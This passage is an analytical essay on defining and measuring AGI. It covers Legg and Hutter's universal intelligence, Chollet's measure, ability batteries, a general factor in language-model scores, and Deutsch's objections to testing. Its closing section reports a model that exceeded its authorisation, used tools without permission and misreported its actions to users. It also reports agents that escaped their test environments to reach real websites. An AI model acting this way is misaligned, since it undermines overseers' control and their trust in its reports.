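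Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 as wrong. Because simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

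A simple example with three environments shows how the formula works. Agent A earns the full reward in the first environment and none in the other two. Agent B earns half the reward in the first and the full reward in the other two.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity and weight, machine 1 | Complexity and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
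| Second | 0 | 1 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| A's score | | | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| B's score | | | about 0.20 | about 0.30 |

On machine 1, A scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and B scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.20. A, the specialist, scores higher because its only skill happens to be in the simplest environment. Specialists usually do badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter work out that even a crude agent, which keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and mostly repeats the best one, would score higher than Deep Blue.

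### The choice of machine

Machine 2 in the table swaps the complexities of the first two environments, which reverses the ranking. This can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with built-in commands for board games can describe chess in fewer bits than a general-purpose one.

Changing the universal computer used to measure an environment's complexity, K, changes K by at most the length of a translator, because any universal computer can run a translator that imitates any other. This limit is the same however complex the environment is. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so if the translators in both directions are ten bits long, the weight can still change by a factor of about a thousand.

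Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that without some such restriction the effect has almost no limit. They used the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. They described an environment that gives no reward, ever, if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward if it starts with any other. They then chose a reference machine that gave this environment nearly all the weight in the measure. With that machine, AIXI scores almost zero and any agent that starts with a different action scores nearly 1.

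Leike and Hutter used a related construction to show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score under some choice of machine. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped propose, is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural, which weakens the reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. They discuss one attempt to define natural machines, by Markus Müller, which looked for machines that other machines can imitate with short programs. It ended in a proof that the ranking it needed does not exist. Requiring a short translator from some standard machine does not help either, because somebody still has to choose the standard. The objection has less force when one agent does at least as well as another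 in every environment, since then no choice of weights can rank it lower. The ranking of agents A and B depends on the weights because each does better than the other in some environment.

### From the formula to a test

Even after someone chooses a machine, no general procedure can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. The length of any program that describes the environment is therefore only an upper limit on K.

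Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a defect in a definition. Mathematicians define randomness in a way that nobody can fully check, then test sequences for as many kinds of regularity as they can. A practical test of intelligence could likewise generate programs at random, use each one as an environment, and average the agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

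José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, though the estimate improves the longer the test runs. As AGI Society describes it, a program generates interactive environments and the test measures how well the agent adapts to them, with allowance for agents of very different ability and speed. This removes the need to know K exactly, but whoever writes the generator still decides which environments are common and which are rare, the choice that Leike and Hutter criticised. Because the generator is published software, a critic can change that choice and see whether the ranking of agents changes.

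### Skill that somebody paid for

Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would do especially well on their scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might outscore it. Chollet rejects the absolute scale because humans are specialised. He argues that human bodies can climb Everest and swim across lakes but are unfit for nearly every place in the universe, and that human minds have similar limits. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest. He therefore measures intelligence over a stated scope of tasks, and for AI he recommends the tasks that matter to humans.

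He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" within that scope, after allowing for the system's priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty concerns how far the test situations differ from those in the practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

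Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well. One has played twenty hands, another has played twenty million, and the third has never played but uses a strategy that its programmer wrote. All three would get the same mark on a test of skill. Chollet would say that the developers of the second and third programs "bought" the skill, with training data and built-in knowledge respectively. Since developers can in principle produce any level of skill at any one task in these ways, no level of skill at a single task proves intelligence. If the first program began with no special knowledge of card games, its mark is the only one of the three that is much evidence of how a program would manage with the next game.

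Universal intelligence gives a different result in such cases. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing in a table what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. The table would be similar to Block's conversation machine, and by Legg and Hutter's measure it would be extremely intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence because they don't mind how an agent works inside. Chollet would count the table as prior knowledge and credit whoever compiled it. On this point he is close to Deutsch, who also wants to know where the knowledge came from.

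The two measures differ less in how they treat speed of learning. An agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme collects rewards from its first action, so learning slowly lowers its score. Legg and Hutter do not count hardware. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet's formal version distinguishes the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game and then freeze it, the frozen network is the skill program and the training procedure is the intelligent system. For a finished language model, this means an examiner should look at how quickly it learns something new during the test, and give much less weight to what it could already do.

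Applying the definition is hard because few people know in detail what is in a model's training data, and nobody can list everything a human adult has experienced. Chollet therefore sets tasks that are new to everybody and need only the knowledge that infants seem to have, such as that objects do not vanish, that some things act to reach goals, and that small numbers can be added. He built the ARC benchmark on this principle. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark's successors, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

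Some readers find Chollet's definition too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. A retired judge who learns new card games slowly may still give better advice than anyone else in town. Chollet says he only wants a definition that is useful for research, and does not claim that his is the one true definition.

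### Batteries of abilities

Psychologists usually test people with a battery, a set of tests of different abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this method to AI. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores correlate. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

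The battery has ten domains, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available and publish the result. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, a grader might show a model a story and ask it the next day to summarise the ending. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models.

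| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for these two models, which newer models have since overtaken. The totals are less interesting than the unevenness of the scores behind them, with GPT-5 getting full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such gaps, for example by having a model hold an enormous amount of text in working memory because it can't form lasting memories. They warn that a workaround can look like general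 ability until a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed would get nine points towards AGI even if it remembered nothing between sessions, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average and proposes a score that depends on how consistent a system is across domains. The choice of average can matter a great deal, since GPT-5 would get zero if a grader multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root.

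Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, say that other weights could be reasonable, and give the example of a system that scores 90 in total but has a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They could have added that the weights matter less than they seem to. As long as every domain has some weight, a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks in all ten. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. The weights do affect how far from AGI a system appears to be and how systems with different strengths rank. A forecast that extends the rise from 27 to 57 up to 100 therefore depends heavily on them.

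### Levels of AGI and cognitive profiles

The levels of AGI that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 set several thresholds, rather than the single one set by a total of 100. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general version. The scheme did not come with a set of tests, so two people could agree on the levels and still place the same system at different ones.

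In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to fill that gap. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would give a system many private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then calculate what percentage of those people the system beat in each faculty.

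The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of imaginary systems. The researchers say existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real systems and have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to create better tests.

One of the imaginary systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which is a considerably higher standard than an ordinary adult meets. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, however. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, the proportion would be one in eleven. A machine could therefore be as general as most people and still have several scores below the median. Whether it counts as AGI would depend on whether "as broad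 as a human" means as broad as a real person or as a composite who is never below the median.

### Is human psychology the right guide?

Legg and Hutter had already doubted in 2007 that human test batteries would work for machines. Such tests assume that the test-taker has more than a collection of separate tricks for answering common IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but a programmer could write one routine for number series, another for patterns of shapes and a third for verbal analogies. The resulting machine might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

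Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list of abilities has to start with them. To catch systems that are only collections of tricks, they advise graders to reword questions or use similar but different ones, and they treat a good score on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Aguilera Briones adds that using an established theory fixes the domains in advance, so a company cannot define intelligence as whatever its model turns out to do well. He also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when somebody prompts it. That would be a large omission for Deutsch, who wants a thinker to choose its own problems.

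Burnell and colleagues are more tentative and call their list of ten faculties a starting point. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities the list leaves out. Some machines, for example, already perceive the world by laser. But they insist that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

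Creativity is not one of the ten. Burnell and colleagues say that people usually call a product creative if it is new and good, but that judging whether something really new is good is highly subjective. They propose measuring abilities that contribute to creativity instead, such as producing many different ideas. This is sensible for a repeatable test, but it leaves out much of what Deutsch means by thinking, because a system might produce many varied ideas without producing one good explanation.

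Tools also make intelligence harder to measure in practice. A person taking a memory test isn't allowed to look up the answers, but AI systems often come with a search engine, and a history quiz then measures how well they search. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the human sample the same tools. They admit that a system's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take. ARC Prize found that one model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

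### Do AI systems' scores rise together?

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains this. Researchers usually measure the pattern with the first principal component, the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of that variation.

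AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks with enough data were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the 19 models with results on five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

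Part of this is due to models improving over time. If people aged three to thirty took tests in reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate very strongly, because toddlers would be bad at all three. Release date has the same effect among models, since early ones were weak at everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, the share fell to 77 per cent and the average correlation to 0.71. This is still higher than the usual human figure, but the two are hard to compare because models from Llama 2 to the reasoning models of late 2024 span a far wider range of ability than a sample of human adults.

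Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at 65.6 per cent, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A smaller study of 29 models, by Burnell and others in 2023, found three related factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor plus some links between particular tests, such as two that both contain mathematics. The number of factors is still open to argument, but in all of these studies most of the scores rise and fall together.

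Krakauer believes that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, the first component accounted for only 64 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. But that figure is based on four models, and he accepts that it cannot settle whether the factor is weakening. He also reports that the benchmarks mostly correlate negatively with each other once he removes the common factor, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation. But much of that negative correlation results from the arithmetic. Removing a nearly equal average of five scores forces what is left to cancel out, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The evidence for specialisation is the pattern around that average, in which advanced mathematics and science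 stay together, as do school arithmetic and programming.

### What a common factor would prove

A strong common factor justifies summarising many benchmarks in one number, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index. If the scores did not rise together, such an index would mostly reflect the choice of benchmarks. The factor also helps predict results on tests that a model has not taken, though only roughly. At a correlation of 0.71, one score accounts for about half of the variation in another.

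A common factor would not prove that any of the models is general. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten pocket calculators, and the more expensive ones are more accurate at division, square roots and logarithms alike. Their scores would rise together almost perfectly, yet none of them could follow a story. A common factor describes how the members of a group differ on the tests they took. It can't reveal an ability that nobody tested, or one that every member lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, and when all the models score zero on a test, there is no variation for a factor to explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its own result that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, so a high score on all ten benchmarks is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears.

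A common factor would not prove that a single ability causes the scores. Psychologists have argued about this since Spearman's time. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Models' scores could also correlate because developers train them on overlapping collections of text from the internet. Also, as Krakauer notes, companies know the benchmarks and work to improve on them, which has no close equivalent in the testing of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses the same statistics on models and calls the analogy with people mathematical "rather than cognitive". Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor looked more like achievement than intelligence, since it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve new kinds of problem.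 Chollet would say that it measures how much skill the developers had given the models through training.

Evidence from outside the tests supports g in people, because g predicts how well they do in education and at work. A general factor in AI scores would need similar evidence, from tasks that are unlike the benchmarks and that developers could not prepare for. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown how their ten faculties relate to performance in real work.

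## Should a system be tested while it is being made? The arguments on both sides

Even if somebody solved these problems and could measure the general intelligence of any finished system, developers would still have to decide whether to use the measure while making one. A climber in fog can use an altimeter to check whether she has reached the top of a mountain whose height she knows. But if she only takes steps that raise the reading, she will probably finish on a smaller hill nearby. Deutsch objects to testing an AI during its creation partly because it could mislead developers in this way, and partly on moral grounds.

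### Deutsch's argument

The argument in Deutsch's 2019 essay is easier to assess in steps:

1. Thinking creates explanatory knowledge.
2. Nobody can fix in advance a criterion that picks out good explanations, because thinkers create and revise their objectives as they go along.
3. An AGI therefore has no testable function. No rule states which output would be a success for a given input.
4. Training a program to pass a test narrows the range of ideas it can have, and so leads away from an AGI.
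5. An AGI would be a person, so narrowing its ideas in this way would also wrong it.

Deutsch's main evidence that training narrows a program's ideas comes from chess. He writes that between Turing's first design in 1948 and the chess engines of 2019, programmers made every improvement by confining the program's attention more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. The resulting engines play superbly but could never get bored and invent a different game, because their programmers have removed the capacity to consider one.

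Deutsch sees a parallel in human prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation, yet they made almost no progress. He blames cultures that rewarded conformity and punished novelty until their members, by adulthood, "had in effect been reduced to AIs". This history is speculative. Small, scattered populations would also have slowed progress, though he thinks population has never been the biggest factor, citing how much ancient Athens achieved compared with the rest of the world.

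His two illustrations concern attempts to turn thinking into a score. One is the online project in which a program practises on human judges. Developers who tried to keep the judges unsure for longer would be like the climber, going up without necessarily getting closer to the goal.

Deutsch's other illustration is an imagined school subject called Disobedience, in which pupils would get extra credit for not turning up. But a pupil who stays away to earn the credit is obeying the school. A teacher could still notice real disobedience, for example when a pupil refuses to copy out a proof because she has found a mistake in it. So the example shows that a school can't produce disobedience by rewarding it, but it doesn't show that nobody can observe disobedience.

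### How much the steps prove

Even somebody who accepts Deutsch's definition of an AGI can question the later steps.

Nobody can write a marking scheme for explanations that nobody has thought of, but a fixed criterion need not specify the ideas that will satisfy it. A computer can check a mathematical proof by fixed rules even if the method is new to mathematicians. Explanations have no such checker, but they have to get some things right. A theory of the tides that predicts high water at the wrong hour is flawed, whatever its other merits. Tests can therefore rule out bad explanations even if no test can certify a good one. Deutsch could reply that a thinker may also change the question. A mathematician may decide halfway through that her theorem is not worth proving, and prove a better one instead. A program that only checks proofs of the original theorem would reject her new proof.

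The claim that an AGI has no testable function is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody could specify everything an AGI should do, or that there is nothing about it to test. An editor can find out whether a novelist can tell a story without being able to specify her next book. Similarly, an AGI ought to be able to learn a new card game if it wants to. But Deutsch insists that an AGI could refuse to show what it can do, so a failed test would be hard to interpret. Teachers have the same difficulty with bored pupils, and usually cope by asking in another way or finding something the pupil cares about.

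Whether training narrows a program's ideas depends on how many ways there are to do well. A chess engine can win only by playing chess. Developers also train language models on a fixed, testable objective, predicting the next piece of a text, but the texts are about almost everything, so the same model can discuss chess, tax law and sonnets. It is hard to say that this training narrows a model the way chess programmers narrowed their engines, although Deutsch can answer that having many topics is different from choosing one's own aims.

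Human evolution is a more awkward case for him, because he calls it the only known case of thought starting anywhere in the universe. Genes spread according to how many copies they leave, which is about as fixed as a criterion can be, yet evolution produced people who can choose celibacy. Deutsch believes that it favoured brains that were good at preserving cultural knowledge, and that being able to innovate brought little or no advantage at the time. If so, creative thought appeared without any selection for innovation, as he would expect. But it also appeared during relentless selection for something else, so selection cannot always prevent thinking from arising. He objects on moral grounds to evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world, without saying that it could not work. He says that the experiment, if it succeeded, would be "the most immoral in history", because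 nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering on the way.

The moral objection to testing applies only once the system is a person, and Deutsch did not think any AI of his day was one. In the version of his earlier essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he says that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not qualify as an AGI. On this view, tests wrong nobody until an AGI is running. Once it is running, he regards programming it as education, and the danger is that developers will keep testing and adjusting it without noticing that it has become a person. Anyone who wants them to stop testing therefore faces a difficulty, because developers need some way to find out whether the system is a person.

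Not every test wrongs the person who takes it. Adults take driving tests without losing control of their lives. Deutsch says it would be "poison" for an AGI to have its decisions *dominated* by external rewards and punishments, but an occasional quiz that it was free to skip would hardly do that.

### From fixed objectives to any testing

Deutsch warns against "any testing" of a system while it is being created. This warning is much broader than his objection to training a program towards a fixed objective, and he supports it only with a comparison to human education.

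Suppose an engineer has a theory of thinking which implies that her program should detect when two of its beliefs contradict each other. If she runs the program and it detects nothing, she learns that her theory or her code contains a mistake. She has tested the program during its creation, but she has not rewarded it, punished it or moved it up a scale. Without such tests, she would have to get the whole design right on paper. Deutsch finds it plausible that a single idea stands between us and AGI, but even a single idea would probably have bugs when first written as a program.

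Deutsch's case against teaching by instruction comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "there is no such thing as instruction from without" and held that people learn by trial and the elimination of error. Deutsch concludes that new intelligences must carry out and control their own learning. Popper's view is a good reason to doubt that teachers can transfer knowledge directly to pupils, but a weaker reason to object to tests set by other people, who are often better at finding our errors than we are. Physicists, for example, don't choose which experiments their rivals perform. Popper himself argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that science owes its objectivity to scientists' public criticism of one another, not to the impartiality of any one of them.

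A scientist whose theory fails a test can argue that the apparatus was faulty or that the experiment tested something else, or she can abandon the theory and think of another. Popper liked to say that people can let their theories die in their place. Today's AI systems normally have neither protection. The training program adjusts a model after a wrong answer whether or not the question was a good one, and when developers choose between versions, they discard the whole version that did badly rather than one of its ideas. Popper's account therefore supports a rule against imposing on a thinker a test that it cannot criticise or survive, which is narrower than Deutsch's rule. If today's systems were thinkers, this narrower rule would forbid much of what developers do to them, but it would still allow examinations.

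### Searching without an objective

One argument against objectives comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the best (usually those closest to the goal), changes them at random and repeats the process. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely this process is to fail, because the steps that lead to the goal may not look like progress. Their example is the woven finger trap, a tube that tightens when a person tries to pull her fingers out, so she has to push them further in to escape.

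They proposed to ignore the goal and look for new behaviour instead, a method they called novelty search. They tried it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze:

1. The program creates 250 small neural networks, each of which can steer a robot.
2. Each network steers for a fixed time, and the program records only where the robot ends up.
3. The program works out how unusual that place is, by averaging its distance from the nearest places where other robots have ended up.
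4. It adds sufficiently unusual places to a permanent archive, so that later robots get little credit for going back to them.
5. It breeds new networks from those with the most unusual results, making random changes that can add neurons and connections, and starts again.

A robot's novelty is ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the place where it ended up and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places in the archive and the current population. In the maze, "dist" is the square of the straight-line distance. If k is 3, a robot that ends up 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that ends up 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours scores about 122, even if it is in a corridor that leads away from the goal.

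Lehman and Stanley compared this with a conventional search, which gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the goal, and with one that scored robots at random. Everything else was the same.

| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by search for the goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
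| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tried |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot on the correct route must first move well away from the goal. The search for the goal kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends, and it did no better than chance. (The paper later reports four successes for this search instead of three, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, the search for the goal needed about three times as many trials as the other method, an average of 56,334 against 18,274.

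Another of their experiments shows that a single score can leave out useful information. They ran novelty search again in the hard maze, but recorded only each robot's distance from the goal, not its position. The number of successful runs fell from 39 to 11. This version of the program could not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the only route out if both were equally far from the goal.

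Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, it produced robots that travelled an average of 4.04 metres in fifteen seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred to go as far as possible. Many of the robots bred for distance never learned to take repeated steps. A robot that is starting to swing its legs usually falls over, so a search that rewards only distance discards it.

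Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to mislead a search for the goal, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of how often real problems are misleading. Their objective was also crude, because it measured the straight-line distance to the goal. If they had measured the distance along the corridors, a robot's score would have risen all the way along the correct route. But that requires knowing the route, which anyone can find by looking at a maze but nobody knows for AGI.

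The maze with missing walls is stronger evidence against the idea that researchers could find an AGI by looking for novelty. Once robots could leave the maze, they could keep reaching new places by wandering the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, not significantly better than the 2 for objective-based search. The range of possible programs is surely more like that open space than a walled maze, and most new behaviour in it would be worthless. Lehman and Stanley suggested that a search might require every candidate to meet some minimal standard, as organisms have to reproduce. That would put a pass-or-fail test back into the process. They also warned against concluding that novelty search is simply "better", and thought that conventional objectives were good for improving a solution once a search had found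 one.

The experiment supports Deutsch's view that a program can miss a goal because somebody trained it to get closer to that goal, but it doesn't support avoiding tests. Novelty search measures every candidate and uses the result to decide which of them reproduce, so it is a development test, though one that doesn't measure progress. The experiment also illustrates his remark about recognition. The program checked after every trial whether a robot had reached the goal, so that it could stop when one had, but this check didn't affect which robots reproduced and so didn't help produce one that succeeded.

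### Turing's child machine

Turing's plan for making a thinking machine involved testing it from the start. Turing (1950) guessed that a program for playing the imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to write the program, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

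Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one and see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the "judgment of the experimenter" as natural selection. He expected it to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

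The experimenter uses a development test to choose between versions, but she has no fixed scoring rule. She is also better placed than the judge in Deutsch's online project, because she looks for why a machine learns badly and does not treat her own uncertainty as a measure of its progress. Woolley and Stanley later added a similar kind of selection to novelty search. A person picks the interesting behaviours from a set shown on a screen, and the program breeds from those.

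Turing was also cautious about rewards and punishments. He had used them to teach one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions and receives a blow for every "no". The poem has about 1,200 characters, and a common estimate for English is about one bit of information per character, so even a child who chose every question perfectly would need over a thousand questions and receive about six hundred blows. Turing concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving instructions.

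On this point Turing and Deutsch are fairly close. They differ more about obedience. In Turing's example of how a taught machine might reason, the machine accepts that everything its teacher says is true and therefore starts its homework. Deutsch describes every program to date as a "Totally Obedient Moron" and wants a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". But Turing also thought that intelligent behaviour presumably involves a slight departure from the complete discipline of ordinary computation.

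Comparing child machines helps only if a machine that learns a little better is also a little closer to thinking. If, as Deutsch suspects, one missing idea separates AI from AGI, a hundred child machines without that idea could differ greatly in how well they learn yet all be equally far from thinking. An experimenter might spend years improving them without getting any closer to a machine that thinks.

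Turing's plan would also become morally difficult if it succeeded. An experimenter who keeps the better of two child machines has to decide what to do with the worse one. Deutsch thinks that taking away the computer an AGI is running on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. Turing said only that his definitions of reward and punishment did not assume the machine had feelings.

### The engineers' case

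The best-known argument for shared tests is that they have worked. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho gave much of the credit for machine learning's success to the common task framework. Researchers receive the same training data and compete at the same task, and a referee automatically scores their programs on data they have not seen. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted this method in the 1980s for speech recognition and translation. Critics had complained that impressive demonstrations in these fields were hiding a lack of progress. A shared score makes even a one per cent improvement visible, so other teams can copy it and add their own.

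Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, has argued that they can be useful even when their scores are misleading, because their ranking of models often stays the same on new data. A developer choosing between two methods needs only the ranking.

Deutsch does not deny any of this. He calls training to a testable objective useful "in other applications", and speech recognition is one of them, since every recording has a correct transcript. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program an AI is the opposite of an AGI. On that view, decades of rising benchmark scores are no evidence that testing brings AGI closer.

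This reply could protect his position from any evidence if he counted everything that developers achieve with tests as mere AI. But he accepted that Altman's hypothetical GPT-8 would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If a company produced such a model by the usual methods, with benchmarks and rewards at every stage, it would be very hard to argue that testing is counterproductive.

### Testing to protect other people

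Someone who thinks tests are useless for creating intelligence may still want developers to use them, because an untested system can harm people who had no part in making it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it internally. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and in reporting what it had done. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was not always honest with users about its actions. It also continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools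 even when that might be unsafe.

The improvement that made the model more useful may also have made these faults more serious, since a system that works longer without help has more chances to do something nobody approved. Users would have struggled to discover the problem themselves, because one of the faults was that the model described its own work inaccurately.

For the decision about release, this was a final test. But according to Begeek's *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d'OpenAI* (2026), the company is keeping the model's technical base and plans to correct the problems before using it in later versions of GPT-6. The same test will therefore serve as a development test for the next system. The company could hardly avoid this, now that it knows its model misleads users.

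Waiting until a model is finished may also be too late. Begeek reports that OpenAI's agents had several times left their test environments and interacted with real websites and services. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a new model behaves as its developers intend and can stop even OpenAI's own staff from using it. These incidents are a reason to test earlier, but they also show that testing has its own dangers, because testers have to give an agent powerful tools to find out what it will do with them.

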